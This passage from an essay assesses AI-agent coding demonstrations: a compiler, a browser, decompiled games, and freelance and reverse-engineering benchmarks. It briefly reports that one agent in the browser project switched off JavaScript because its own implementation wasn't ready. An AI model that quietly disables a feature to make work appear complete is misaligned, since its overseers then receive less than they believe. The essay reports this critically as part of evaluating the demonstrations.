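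Lattner's suspicion fits other faults better. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), by another compiler specialist, found that the compiler accepts many invalid programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a bundle of unrelated values or declare the same name twice. If the agents' tests consisted mostly of valid programs, as seems likely, they would rarely have exposed this fault. The review also found code for an optimisation meant to avoid computing the same thing twice, but in a few trials it had no effect on the compiler's output. A test that checks only whether a program gives the right answer would not catch this.

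Regehr thought that many programmers couldn't build a compiler this capable in six months, but that it "isn't even a useful prototype" for people who work on production compilers.

### Questions for any demonstration

Six questions help to decide what a demonstration proves, whether it is one function or a whole program:

- How many attempts did it take?
- Who chose the task?
- What checked the result?
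- Was similar code already public?
- How much did people steer the work?
- Can the program be maintained?

For the compiler, the independent tests answer the question about checking well. The record on the rest is uneven.

Carlini had set the same task for earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The 2,000 sessions were steps in one project, not separate attempts, and he does not say how many full runs he made with Opus 4.6. That number matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether another $20,000 would buy a second working compiler, though not much to someone asking only whether the model could build one at all.

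**Choice of task.** Carlini, who works for the company that sells Claude, chose the task himself. He wanted one the model could only just manage, which is a better reason for choosing a task than knowing it will look good, and he reported where the model failed. Still, a compiler is a favourable kind of hard task because, as Lattner points out, compilers are built in well-defined layers and there is a clear test of whether they work.

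Plenty of similar code already existed. GCC and LLVM, the open-source compiler project that includes Clang, have been public for decades. Lattner thinks that Claude in effect translated large parts of both into Rust, and he recognised LLVM's concepts and names in the design. Shape of Code searched for some of the comments in Claude's code and found no matches. These findings are compatible, since a translation into another language with new comments would not match word for word. Determining how much Claude reused would require a search of its training data, like the one GitHub did for Copilot in 2021.

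Carlini calls the work a "clean-room" implementation because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the programmers never saw the original code, which would not be true of a model trained on that code. Lattner saw nothing new in the design, so the compiler is good evidence that Claude can assemble known methods into a large working system, but not that it can invent new methods.

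The record shows what kind of help Carlini gave the agents, but not how much. He did not write the code or review it with them. But he did assign some of them special roles, such as removing duplicate code, and he worked out why they were stuck on the kernel, which took expertise. The prompts would show more, but Shape of Code noted that Anthropic had not released them, and guessed that they specified in detail how the parts should fit together. Carlini's account suggests otherwise, but outsiders can't check without the prompts.

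**Maintenance.** Carlini tried hard to fix several known faults but had limited success, because changes often broke something else. Regehr's eleven repairs went much better, although he did not read the new code and doesn't know whether the fixes are good in other ways. Fixing a small bug is also easier than adding a missing part. Both efforts lasted only weeks, and agents' programs in SlopCodeBench got harder to extend as they grew.

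### A browser and a reconstructed game

A month before the compiler, Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, announced that a swarm of AI agents had built a web browser that "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reported in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that his post drew more than 6 million views. The company's own account, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents writing over a million lines of code in close to a week. It includes a screenshot but no test results.

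Two days after that account appeared, embedding-shapes (2026) tried to build the browser and got 34 errors, as described in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*. None of the latest 100 saved versions compiled cleanly, and Cursor had not provided build instructions or identified a working version. Cursor added instructions a few days later. Willison (2026) followed them and got a working window, as described in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page and his own site were legible, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

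Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, later explained the errors in an interview. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents could save code with small errors so that they would not delay one another, and that at the peak they saved thousands of versions an hour. At that rate, 100 versions would cover only a few minutes, so embedding-shapes' search does not show that the browser had never worked. Cursor was still responsible for identifying a working version.

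The interview also includes answers to some of the other questions, none of which a viewer could have learned from the original screenshot. Nobody could redirect a run once it had started, only stop it. The agents chose most of the outside libraries, including one that handles part of the page layout, which Lin thought the agents should perhaps have written themselves. One agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because the browser's own version wasn't ready.

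By October 2026, hobbyists were using agents to decompile commercial games, which means reconstructing their source code. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the source code written for a function must compile to exactly the same bytes as the function in the published game. This used to take groups of volunteers years. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes running agents on a first-person shooter for three months, with help from other hobbyists. The token count in his title is more than 200 times what the compiler used. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009, and reports that 83% of the functions match the original exactly.

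A byte-for-byte match is stronger evidence than any number of unit tests, since identical machine code does the same thing on every input. It doesn't show whether the source code is readable, and the 83% figure doesn't show how well the other functions work. People can also try to raise the percentage for its own sake. The site decomp.dev, where hobbyists tracked their progress on many games, announced in October that it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes its administrator as writing that AI speeds up the work significantly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". The administrator also complained about people using up tokens to raise a percentage, and about others rushing out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still reconstructing.

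### Why a reference helps so much

In all three projects, the agents could check their work against an external reference. They had test suites and GCC for the compiler, and the original program for the game. For the browser, Lin supplied the published web standards and reference images, and the model compared its screenshots with the images. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes much of the new wave of decompilation to having an answer to check against.

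A simple calculation from Shape of Code shows why this matters. The compiler has 351 files. If an agent got each one right 90% of the time, with no way to find its mistakes, the chance that all of them would be right is

$$0.9^{351} \approx 10^{-16}$$

Even if each file had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be only about 3%. But agents that can detect a wrong file can keep repairing files until the tests pass, so the number of errors matters less than whether the tests catch them.

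The model made steady progress on hundreds of separate tests, then stalled when the only test was whether a single enormous program, the Linux kernel, worked. The same model recovered once GCC could be used to narrow down the location of each error. This is a single case, but it suggests that the quality of the feedback mattered as much as the model's ability.

Much real work does have a reference of this kind. Lin describes agents moving Cursor's own editor from one web framework to another over more than three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's automatic tests but still needed careful review. Replacing an old system and making a program faster are similar, because the old version shows what the new one should do.

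A company that wants a new product has no old version to copy. Somebody has to decide what the program should do, and many of its faults will be ones nobody thought to test for. If the agents write the tests, they may build in their own misunderstandings. The compiler fits this pattern. It did best where the tests were strict, and worse on speed, code quality and rejecting invalid programs, where the tests were looser or absent. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that agents could build a new payroll system than the compiler's size suggests, even though the payroll system might be much simpler.

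### Chosen projects and fixed tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work without such a reference. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The agent gets the client's brief and files but not the freelancer's finished work. People then judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. Many of the projects, such as video animation and architectural drawings, involve little or no programming.

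In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on the top score is about plus or minus 6 percentage points, so the rise is far too large to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the freelancer on more than half of the projects.

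GPT-6 Astra's results show how much the kind of task matters. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a fixed set of tasks in working out what compiled programs do. Astra fully solved 88.0% of them with one attempt each and 99.2% within four attempts. The gap between that 88% and the 21% on freelance projects can't all be due to the lack of a reference, because the freelance projects also need skills such as drawing and editing video. But someone who had seen only the reconstructed games would have badly overestimated how often the model could satisfy a freelance client.

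A fixed set of tasks can show this because its results include the failures. Unlike chosen projects, it also allows a fair comparison between models, since they all attempt the same work.

But a fixed set of tasks covers only what its designers thought to include. A score of 2.5% on freelance projects was little indication that four months later agents would write a compiler able to build Linux. Designers also tend to choose tasks they expect to be difficult but not impossible for current models, and collecting and checking those tasks takes time. Someone with an idea and a budget can try a much harder project on the day a model comes out. OpenAI's model wrote a palindrome checker on stage in May 2020, more than a year before HumanEval existed to measure that ability.

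People who follow the field closely also learned from the 2026 projects. Carlini had not expected the compiler to be anywhere near possible so early in the year. Willison had predicted that by 2029 somebody would build a browser mostly with AI, and Cursor's browser was roughly the quality he had in mind.

Repeating a demonstration can give some of the benefits of both. Carlini gave each new Claude model the same compiler project, so his account includes the earlier failures and gives a much more precise date for the improvement than a single success could. But to measure a success rate, he would have to run the project many times with the same model, at up to $20,000 a run.
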